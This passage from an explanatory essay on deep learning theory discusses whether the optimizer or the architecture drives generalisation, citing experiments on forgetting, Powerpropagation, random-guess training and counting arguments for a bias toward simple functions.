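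These results refute the claim that only the dataset matters, at least for brief training on top of an existing model. They are weaker evidence against Betker's claim about convergence, which concerned large models trained for a long time. A few thousand lists of numbers determine very little of a language model's behaviour, so the student's starting point can strongly influence the result.

### Does the optimizer affect how networks generalise?

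Pascanu and colleagues argue that the architecture determines which functions a network can represent, and the optimizer helps determine which of those functions training can reach. In one of their small experiments, networks learned to recognize the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, without seeing the earlier digits again. The networks all saw the same images in the same order, but those trained with Adam ended up accurate only on the last pair, while those trained with Shampoo still recognized some of the earlier digits.

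They also discuss Powerpropagation, a method that encourages sparse networks, where most weights are close to zero and engineers can remove them. In a simple version, the network uses φ² in place of each positive weight θ, and training adjusts φ. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, a small step changes φ by −2ηφg, which changes θ by about −4ηθg. Small weights therefore hardly move, and many stay near zero. Pascanu and colleagues point out that the optimizer could instead scale each weight's step by a power of the weight's size, with no change to the network. They accept the implication that changing the network might do anything that changing the optimizer can. The sparsity comes from the change to the network or the optimizer, not from the data.

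The optimizer sometimes matters less for average performance. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) compares seven optimizers and reports that the loss falls roughly as D^(−1/3), where D is the amount of data, when each optimizer has a well-chosen learning rate. Halving the loss therefore takes about eight times as much data with any of them.

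Other researchers doubt that networks need the optimizer's help to generalise. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested methods that don't use gradients. The simplest, guess-and-check, draws random weights until the network classifies every training example correctly. Networks found this way did about as well on new examples as networks trained with SGD, at least with very small training sets. The sets had to be small because guessing quickly becomes impractical as examples are added. If a random network had an even chance of classifying each example correctly, it would take about a thousand guesses to get 10 examples right and about a billion to get 30 right.

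Chiang and colleagues also found networks that fit the training data but generalise badly, by changing the objective to reward wrong answers on the test examples. SGD and random guessing usually don't find such networks, which suggests that they occupy a small part of the space of possible weights.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, explain why that might be so. Suppose each weight can be −1, 0 or 1, and a simple function needs only some of the network's units. If a spare unit has ten incoming weights and its outgoing weights are all zero, the incoming weights can take any of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations without changing what the network does. A function that needs every unit has far fewer versions. Random guessing therefore favours simple functions, although nobody told it to. Madhow and Wang proved a similar result for weights that vary continuously. If a network of width w and depth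 d can explain the data, a random network of width W and depth D that fits n examples has an error rate of at most about

wdWD / n

ignoring constants and logarithms. With w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 200,000, although the large network has about 9 million weights.

There is a strong case for crediting the architecture with the preference for simple functions, because it determines how many settings of the weights produce each function. Madhow and Wang describe the approach of Mingard and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), as treating SGD as a form of Bayesian sampling, in which a function's chance of selection depends on how probable it was before training and how well it fits the data. To the extent that SGD behaves this way, its preference for simple functions comes from the architecture and the distribution of initial weights.

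However, these results show only that a network can generalise without a helpful optimizer. The optimizer might still be enough where the architecture gives no help, as in the either-suffices table. Geiping and colleagues' finding that image classifiers don't need the noise of small batches is limited in the same way. Chiang and colleagues also compared accuracy rather than learned mechanisms.

The proof also does not show that architecture is sufficient by itself. Its guarantee is useful only if a small network can fit the data. With random labels, the same architecture could still fit the data, but there would be no simple rule to learn.
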